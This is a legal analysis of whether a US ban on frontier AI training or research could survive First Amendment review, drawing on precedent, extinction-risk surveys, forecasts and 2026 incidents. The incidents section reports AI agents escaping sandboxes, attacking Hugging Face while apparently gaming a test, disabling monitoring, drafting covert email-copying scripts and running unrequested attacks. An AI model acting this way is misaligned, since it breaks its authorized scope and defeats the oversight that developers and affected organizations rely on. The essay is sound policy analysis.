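There is historical support for the idea that withholding a paper can slow a weapons program. Mark and Scher recount how physicists led by Leo Szilard held back results during the Second World War. One unpublished paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Szilard's colleagues agreed to keep quiet, however, so no court had to decide whether forcing them to would violate the First Amendment.

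In one respect, the weights ban is easier to defend than Warren's injunction. Warren wrote, "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," and a country that used Morland's article would still have needed factories and nuclear material. Someone who downloads a model's weights has the finished model and needs only computers to run it. If the model is dangerous, publishing its weights is closer to giving away a bomb than to explaining how one works. The research ban is more like the injunction, because a paper only explains a method.

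### What the ruling is worth as precedent

Warren was a trial judge, so his decision does not bind any other judge. Because he was ruling on a preliminary injunction, the government only had to show that it was likely to win. He worked from affidavits and did not hear the experts cross-examined.

Warren predicted that the case would reach the Supreme Court, but the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1, 1979, after the government gave up (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979). No higher court decided whether the injunction was constitutional, and the Seventh Circuit never decided whether the Atomic Energy Act can restrict information that a private citizen works out alone. The second question matters for Mark and Scher's suggestion to use the Act as a model for classifying AI research.

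Another judge could still find Warren's reasoning persuasive. The First Amendment Encyclopedia describes the case as one of the few in American history in which a court stopped publication of a story. Government lawyers would have few other cases to cite on information that might lead to mass death. The challenger could answer that the injunction did not keep the information secret and that the predicted harm never came.

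### Volokh's exception for extraordinary harms

Warren had to compare the hydrogen bomb article to a report on troop movements to fit it within *Near*. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), the law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a separate First Amendment exception for information this dangerous. The paper covers speech that helps some people commit crimes but also has lawful uses, such as a chemistry textbook that explains how explosives work.

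Volokh thinks strict scrutiny cannot settle these cases because courts use "narrow tailoring" in two senses. In the more demanding sense, a law must leave lawful uses of the speech mostly alone. For example, the Supreme Court would not let cities ban leafleting to prevent litter, because they could punish the people who littered. In the more forgiving sense, a law may restrict lawful uses if nothing narrower would prevent the harmful ones. Volokh cites *Burson*, in which the Court let Tennessee ban all campaigning near the polls because police could not easily pick out the campaigners who intimidated voters. The research ban would probably fail under the demanding sense, since most people who read AI papers have no plan to train a banned model, but it would have a chance under the forgiving one.

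Volokh would protect most speech that could help people commit crimes, even if it slightly raised the number of murders. But he would let the government restrict speech that substantially helps cause extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack that could kill tens of thousands of people. The harm would not have to be imminent, because a terrorist can use bomb instructions months after reading them. Volokh rejects the idea that scientific speech deserves less protection than political speech, so the government could not justify restricting a paper by calling it merely technical.

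He also would not ask courts to estimate how likely someone is to misuse the information, because he thinks that is too difficult. This is reasonable for a working bomb design, since the bomb's effects are known. It is a serious problem for AI, where people largely disagree about whether the catastrophe could happen at all. If courts looked only at the number of deaths, the government could qualify for the exception by describing a terrible enough scenario. The exception would be much better suited to a paper on using AI to make a deadly virus than to one on making AI training cheaper.

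Volokh raises several objections to his own proposal. People could not properly debate whether to regulate a laboratory chemical if nobody could explain what terrorists might make with it. Secrecy could also hurt defenders more than attackers. A 2001 paper described a mousepox virus that could overcome a vaccine. It warned governments about a threat they needed to prepare for, but it might also help someone make a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus. The example statute exempts research on detecting dangerous behavior in AI systems to protect defensive work, though some papers would help both attackers and defenders.

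The exception would also require people to trust the government more than free speech law normally requires, since they could not examine the suppressed information. Judges might also gradually extend the exception to less dangerous speech. Steven Gey, a law professor who largely agreed with Volokh's analysis, wrote that the protection it offered would depend on how narrowly courts read the exceptions. Volokh quoted the comment in a 2005 blog post, *Does My Academic's Heart Good*. Applying the exception to the research ban would be a large extension, from instructions for making a weapon to any method that makes a general-purpose technology much cheaper to build.

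Volokh still tentatively thinks a narrow exception is worth the risk. He suspects that judges would allow such restrictions anyway, as Warren did, and that a rule limited to extraordinary harms would give them less reason to weaken protection for other speech. He is less confident that Warren's injunction was necessary, because a country with enough industry to build a hydrogen bomb probably had scientists who could work out the design without Morland's help.

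Enforcement has also become harder since 1979. After a lawsuit led a publisher to withdraw a manual for contract killers, people who objected to censorship posted copies online. Volokh found eight copies with two Google searches.

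## Expert surveys and forecasts as evidence of extinction risk

Surveys and forecasts can show a court that many AI researchers take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, but they cannot establish how likely extinction is. In the larger studies, the median estimate ranges from about 0.4 percent to 10 percent depending on who answers, and the 10 percent figure also covers outcomes other than extinction. The government would still need this evidence because, unlike with hydrogen bombs, it cannot point to a test that proved the danger.

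### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the version of the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

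AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It emailed 19,874 researchers and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analyzed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the same question had doubled to 10 percent, while the mean had risen only to 18.3 percent. The middle half of the estimates ran from 1 percent to 25 percent, as Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

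The government would argue that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a comparable outcome. The challenger would reply that this half is about 760 people, or 4 percent of those AI Impacts emailed for its survey. But the 4 percent figure counts everyone who didn't answer as unworried, which is no more justified than assuming they agree with those who did.

A low response rate distorts the result only if the people who reply differ from those who don't. Researchers who fear AI might be more willing to answer, although AI Impacts tried to prevent this by revealing little about the subject in its invitations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of the opposite bias, that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field. AI Impacts probably also reached too few people at the leading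 companies, which now publish less at the conferences where it finds participants. Katja Grace, who led the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that people underestimate the survey's robustness because of misunderstandings.

Selection can strongly affect survey results when the respondents chose to attend an event about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before one such event at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question was between 40 and 60 percent.

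### What the question covers

The AI Impacts question combines extinction with severe disempowerment, which would include AI systems taking permanent control while people lived on without power. Nobody knows how much of the 10 percent estimate reflects such outcomes. The government could define its interest more broadly, as keeping humanity in control of its future. But a judge could not measure control as easily as survival, and Harvard's goals failed strict scrutiny partly because they were hard to measure.

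*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an AI system that wrecked the world's institutions would need some further way to kill everyone who remained. Some studies cover disasters far smaller than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk and judged 18 of them more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so the result is almost no evidence about extinction.

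The wording of a question can also change the answers. In the December 2024 survey, researchers thought there was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. A challenger would argue that this gap gives a court reason to doubt the same researchers' estimates of extinction risk. The government could answer that those estimates depended less on wording, since combining three versions of the extinction question gave a mean of 18.2 percent, almost the same as the main version alone.

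The critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that asking the question this way promotes the idea of an existential threat. Another survey, in which more than 4,000 AI researchers described their main worry in their own words, gives their concern some support. Only 3 percent named existential risk, as Portfolio notes. The two results are compatible, because someone can see a 10 percent chance of disaster and still worry more about problems that already exist.

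Respondents to the AI Impacts survey also disagreed about slowing down. When asked what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a slower pace and 34 percent chose a faster one. Opinion may have shifted since. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. But this is a policy preference, and a court would still want the reasons behind it.

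### Forecasters and AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and published the results in 2023. The 169 participants included specialists in AI and other threats, as well as superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. They debated one another for months. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so the institute tried paying bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting other participants' forecasts, as it explained in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

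The AI experts gave a median probability of 3 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a population below 5,000. The superforecasters gave 0.38 percent, and neither group persuaded the other.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller project with 22 participants who already disagreed about the risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups worked together to find the questions whose answers, due by 2030, would most change their minds.

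This disagreement between experts and superforecasters may hurt the government's case more than a low response rate, because the two groups still disagreed after hearing each other's arguments. A judge would also have trouble deciding which group to believe. The experts know more about the technology, but people who already fear AI are more likely to become experts on its risks. Superforecasters have proven records, but mostly on questions that resolve within a few years.

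Superforecasters have a weaker record on AI. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This error gives the government a reason to question superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, although underestimating progress in mathematics doesn't mean that they underestimate that risk too.

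*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a new panel between May 19 and June 10, 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. The median estimate was 5 percent among experts and 2.4 percent among superforecasters, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. In the 2022 tournament, the figures for the same kind of catastrophe were 12 percent and 2.1 percent. The gap is smaller now because the experts' figure is lower, but the 2026 panel included different experts, so the change does not show that anyone revised their view.

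| Study | Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
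| Forecasting panel, 2026 | AI experts | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 5% |
| Forecasting panel, 2026 | Superforecasters | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.4% |

The forecast most useful to the government may be the 2026 panel's comparison of rapid and slow AI progress through 2030. The median expert gave such a catastrophe a 10 percent chance by 2100 if progress is rapid and a 2 percent chance if it is slow. The government could argue that a ban would slow progress and reduce the risk by up to eight percentage points. However, nobody asked the experts whether an American law would bring about the slower scenario. A catastrophe that killed 10 percent of humanity would also fall short of extinction, leaving more than 7 billion people alive.

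The Forecasting Research Institute now publishes forecasts made by AI models, which it introduced in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). These forecasts put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 at less than 5 percent, as Harford reports in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). Researchers asked 241 models the AI Impacts question for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), and the answer matched the latest human median. The models may have learned that number from published surveys. A court would have little reason to give such forecasts independent weight, and the challenger could not cross-examine the models.

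### Signed statements

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ..." The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement shows that concern extends beyond a fringe. But it gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at one in a thousand could have signed it. It also proposes no law, and several signers continued building more powerful models.

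The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, comes closer to supporting a ban. It calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The statement would thus keep the ban in place until safety is established, whereas strict scrutiny requires the government to prove that the ban is justified. The signers also include celebrities and politicians, whose names add nothing to the scientific evidence.

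A judge would probably learn more from the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under Bengio's leadership. It reviews research for and against the government's position. Both sides could quote its discussion of loss of control, which says that experts disagree widely about the likelihood and that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving.

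In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider a future in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The paper's 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. A judge might take the concern more seriously because Pachocki and Clark work for companies that a ban would hurt. But faster progress is only one step toward extinction, and the government would need other evidence for the rest.

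Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Other estimates are less clear. The Forecasting Research Institute says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated a 25 percent chance of human extinction, but Amodei's own phrase was that things would go "really, really badly." Harford recounts that Hinton told the BBC 10 percent was "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate, a remark the challenger would cite in court.

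### The skeptics

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that fears of an existential threat were "complete B.S." He argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text and do not understand the physical world well enough to plan in it. He also argues that intelligence does not create a desire to dominate. In his view, evolution gave humans that desire, and engineers can give AI systems safer goals.

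Progress in language models has made LeCun's first argument harder to defend, but he has never claimed that AI will remain weak, because he expects other designs to succeed. His second argument matters more for extinction risk. Researchers who disagree with him answer that an AI system could be dangerous without desiring power, because avoiding shutdown and gaining resources would help it achieve almost any goal. LeCun would be a useful witness for the challenger on either point. If he is right about language models, a ban based on computing power would mostly restrict models that could never become superintelligent.

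Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has spent years criticizing claims that language models are close to general intelligence. He thinks literal extinction is unlikely because people are numerous, widely scattered and resourceful. But he takes lesser catastrophes seriously, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. His testimony would help a challenger dispute the risk of extinction, but his views on regulation might hurt the challenger's case.

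Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that nobody has a sound basis for an extinction probability in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Normal Tech's 2026 repost of their 2024 essay. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. Extinction from AI has no similar cases, and they think comparisons with the extinction of animals or with the industrial revolution reveal nothing about whether people would lose control of a superintelligent system. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid because physics predicts its path, but no such theory exists for AI. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgment, and skill at predicting elections or wars does not prove skill at predicting extinction.

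Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument, similar to strict scrutiny, that a state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject." They give restrictions on openly released models as an example. Their criticism is hard to answer as long as the government relies on a probability estimate. But it applies equally to a confident estimate of 0.001 percent, so it doesn't show that AI is safe. They accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late, which is the government's best reason for not waiting.

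According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors put the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050 between 60 and 80 percent, while others called it low. Another group thought too little was known to estimate the risk, so a median would leave them out.

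As a partial test of forecasters, Harford suggests asking them about smaller disasters first. The 2026 panel did this, and its median expert gave a 62 percent chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. Forecasters who predicted such events accurately would deserve more trust, but a court hearing an early challenge to a ban could not wait for the results.

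### Expert testimony

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the side that calls an expert to show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method. Under *Daubert*, judges consider whether the method has been tested, what its error rate is, whether other specialists have reviewed it, and whether the field accepts it. Extinction forecasts lack testing and error rates. The AI Impacts surveys do better on review, since a scientific journal published the 2023 results, but reviewers could check only how AI Impacts conducted the survey, not whether the respondents were right.

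The hearsay rules create a similar problem. A survey answer is a statement by someone whom the challenger cannot cross-examine. Courts often admit survey answers to show what people believe, as when a company uses a survey to prove that a rival's trademark confuses customers, but Rule 803(3) does not allow them as proof that the belief is true. The government could therefore use the survey to prove that researchers are worried, but not that AI is dangerous. An expert witness may rely on a survey if other specialists would reasonably do so, but the expert must then defend the conclusion in person.

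In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals he handled at work. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with huge doses. The Supreme Court let the trial judge exclude their opinions because a court need not accept a conclusion "connected to existing data only by the ipse dixit of the expert," meaning the expert's unsupported word. A witness who put the risk of extinction from AI at 10 percent would face the same objection. The witness would have a better chance of testifying by explaining how an AI system might escape control and what experiments had shown about each step.

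A judge might still hear the weaker witness, because judges usually decide requests for injunctions without a jury and can admit doubtful testimony but give it little weight. They also apply the rules of evidence loosely when deciding whether to block a law temporarily. The burden of proof is a bigger problem for the government than admissibility under *Daubert*. The skeptics have no tested method for estimating extinction risk either, but they don't need one, because the government fails to prove its case if the judge disregards both sides' estimates.

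### Congressional findings

Congress does not have to follow the rules of evidence, so a committee could base its findings on a survey that a trial judge might exclude. Courts still check the evidence for those findings. In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on indecent telephone messages. Supporters in Congress had claimed that only a ban would keep the messages from children, but the Court found only conclusory statements in the record and no evidence of how well the existing rules worked. An AI ban would be vulnerable in the same way if Congress quoted the 10 percent median and never investigated whether a weaker law would reduce the risk.

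The government can add evidence after a law passes. When the *Turner* case returned to the Supreme Court in 1997, the justices considered both the record before Congress and evidence the parties had gathered during 18 months of further litigation. The government could therefore try to defend an AI ban with a survey published after the law passed, although *Turner* applied only intermediate scrutiny.

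An appeals court usually defers to a trial judge's decision to admit or exclude an expert, but it has more freedom to judge general facts about the world for itself. In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), a man convicted of murder relied on studies suggesting that juries convict more readily when courts keep firm opponents of the death penalty off them. The trial court and the appeals court had accepted the studies, but the Supreme Court examined them itself and criticized several, partly because the participants were not real jurors deciding a real case. It then assumed that the studies were valid and still ruled against him.

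The justices could examine the AI surveys just as closely. They could also read research that no trial judge had screened, because outside groups can describe it in amicus briefs and the justices can find it themselves. Breyer compiled his lists of articles in *Brown* with help from the Court's library.

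## Tests and incidents as evidence of extinction risk

In 2026, AI systems broke into other organizations' computers without anyone telling them to. A court could establish what happened from server logs and the developers' reports, which it could not do with a forecast. But no known incident of this kind killed anyone, so the government would still have to infer most of the steps between a break-in and human extinction.

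### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented incident began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI ran the models as agents, programs that use a model to plan and act with little human direction. It tried to seal the agents off from the internet, but they got out. From July 11 to 13, they attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets.

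OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, the same day that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one, and that an unreleased research model drove most of the activity. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

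The known damage was small. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and no other customer-facing models or applications. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, though it may have meant only its own customers. The slow response helps the government's case more than the damage does. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face had announced it.

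Nobody has found that the agents were trying to hurt people. Hugging Face thought they were looking for the answers to the test, while METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that OpenAI described their actions as an unintended byproduct of trying to solve the test. The government does not need to prove hostility, although a challenger could say that cheating on a test is a long way from killing people. The agents had an ordinary goal and attacked a company that had nothing to do with their assignment, which is roughly how researchers who fear AI expect a more serious accident to start.

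### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April. One of the models created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The disclosure makes it harder to blame the Hugging Face attack on carelessness at one company.

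In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). That month it also reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). On November 18, it described an agent that had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient.

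The total number of incidents is disputed. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Axios reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. The totals differ so much because "loss of control" can mean anything from an attack on another company to an agent ignoring an instruction. A court would learn more from ten cases it understood in detail than from any of these totals.

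The companies hold most of the details of these incidents. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Congress can also issue subpoenas, and the Democrats who won it back in November have stressed the need to regulate AI (Boston 25 News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). A committee that obtained the incident files could build a much stronger record for a ban than one that relied on press coverage.

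Agents sold to the public have misbehaved too, with less serious results. NewCore, an AI agent security company, said two of xAI's Grok Bot agents tried 31 times in five days to open apps on its employees' accounts. One owner had told the bot four times not to act on its own. All the attempts failed, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*.

Some incidents blamed on AI have nothing to do with it. When computer failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration in November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that a contact suspected a superintelligence had caused them. Investigators and the companies attributed them to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. If Congress cited those failures as a reason for a ban, a challenger could discredit the finding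 as easily as doctors discredited the claim about medical schools in *Carhart*.

### What tests have measured

On September 1, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Critical is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal safety rules. Under the 2025 version of those rules, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

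That rating describes what Astra can do on request. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested whether Astra would carry out attacks without being asked. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the institute placed a prerelease version in a simulated network, without OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

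An expert could defend this result in court more easily than an extinction forecast, because other researchers could repeat the test and compare the rates. The result also suggests that unauthorized attacks may become more common as models improve, although two models are too few to establish a trend. The challenger would object that the attacks were simulated and that the test ran without OpenAI's filters.

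Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 helps the challenger more. In September, the company concluded that the model posed a low risk from misalignment, or pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic was judging its own product, but its chief executive had called for slower development the same month, so the company does not dismiss the danger. The government could accept the finding and still defend a ban on future models.

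The most rigorous experiment is in biology, and it provides the least support for a ban. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the other could use only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the main series of tasks, which was the trial's primary outcome. The difference was not statistically significant.

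So few people finished in either group that Hong and colleagues could have missed a moderate benefit. They also tested models from mid-2025, more than a year older than Astra, and studied beginners, who are not the people most likely to make a biological weapon. Still, the result weakens the suggestion in *Governing AI R&D* that the government's easiest argument would be about biological weapons. The incidents of 2026 provide better evidence for loss of control.

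### From a break-in to extinction

Before an AI system could cause human extinction without human help, it would have to act without authorization and do serious harm. That harm would have to grow into a catastrophe, which OpenAI's framework would put at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People would also have to permanently lose the ability to shut the system down by any means.

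| Step | Evidence by December 2026 | What the government would have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized action | Agents from at least two developers broke into outside systems | That more capable agents will do the same |
| Serious harm | Agents copied data and took over servers; no known deaths | That a similar attack could disable a hospital or a power grid |
| Catastrophe | Simulated attacks and executives' predictions | That agents could do damage on this scale before anyone stopped them |
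| Irreversible loss of control | Agents evaded supervision for days, and people then regained control | That agents could survive a determined effort to shut them down |

Even the last step would fall short of extinction, and none of these incidents shows why or how such a system would kill everyone.

Some experts say that loss of control has already happened. In September, a United Nations scientific panel defined it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its computing infrastructure to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. He is probably right by the panel's definition, but OpenAI regained control. A judge hearing an expert use the phrase "loss of control" would need to ask whether the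 expert meant a temporary or a permanent loss.

The incidents nonetheless improve the government's position under the national security cases. AI agents now have a record of breaking into computers, much as China had a record of stealing data in the TikTok case. But the government would have to predict human extinction from AI agents' data theft, not just more theft.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, such an attack could become possible by September 2027. But he was predicting what the agents could do, so a year without an attack would not prove him wrong. Nearly everyone would also survive the damage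 he described.

### What the companies have said

Anthropic would be an obvious challenger of a training ban, and the government could use Amodei's essay against it. Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts an opposing party's statements from the hearsay rule, which is an obstacle to using surveys. Courts also don't require the speaker to have personal knowledge of the subject, so the government could introduce even a forecast that no expert witness could defend under *Daubert*.

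The government could cite many statements by AI developers. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for the world, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). On November 10, Anthropic told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world."

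These statements deserve different weight. Altman's is a loose remark from more than a decade ago. Companies list remote dangers in securities filings to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so Anthropic's warning may reflect its lawyers' caution more than the risk. The company's admission of something it has observed, such as agents disabling its monitoring, is much better evidence. Executives might also exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful, though that explanation is less convincing when they ask for limits on their own business.

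In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed "Pacing the Frontier," a statement asking the federal government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. But The Decoder found from the signers' published comments that they disagreed about what the statement meant. A company could also support building those tools while opposing an immediate ban.

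Company statements would be less useful against a university scientist who challenged the research ban. The scientist did not make those statements, so the government would have to call the executives as witnesses or find another exception to the hearsay rule.

### What their pauses prove

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. It paused again in September after an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company would not resume training its most capable models without additional safeguards, as Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves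 new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Pausing is expensive for companies competing this closely, so the pauses are good evidence that they took the danger seriously. OpenAI's second pause is especially useful to the government because it followed an incident that the safeguards added after July failed to prevent. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars using precautions taken after an accident to prove fault, but it probably would not keep the pauses out of a constitutional case, where the government need not prove fault.

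The challenger could use the same facts to show that milder measures work. OpenAI caught the September incident and stopped the affected training without any statute requiring it to. A law requiring every developer to pause after a serious incident until an outside examiner approved its safeguards would restrict much less than a permanent ban. But a pause works only if someone notices the problem in time. OpenAI took six days to notice the problem in July, and it might have less time with a system capable of causing extinction.

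Voluntary pauses also depend on competitors pausing too, and an agreement to do so may be illegal. Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed agreement with Amodei's essay on the day he published it. Four AI users sued the men's companies on September 18, claiming that the essay was an offer to restrict competition and the replies were acceptances, according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused on November 16 to separate the claims against Musk's company from the rest. The law firm Vinson & Elkins thinks that competitors may lawfully run safety tests together but would have trouble defending an agreement to slow innovation.

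The government could therefore argue that the companies cannot coordinate a slowdown on their own. The challenger could reply that Congress could exempt slowdown agreements from antitrust law, as Amodei proposed for safety discussions, without restricting anyone's speech.

### The nonprofits' lawsuit

Some groups have asked the courts to act without waiting for Congress. On November 12, 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The nonprofits want an immediate injunction to stop each company from building or deploying any AI system more capable than its most advanced current model (Nagle 2026, *Just the Docs*). They also want the court to bar AI systems from directing AI research on their own. Just Security published the documents on November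 13.

The suit makes one claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. The nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights shared by a whole community. They also cite California's policies on safe AI development and unauthorized computer access. According to Athrappully, they rely as well on a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously.

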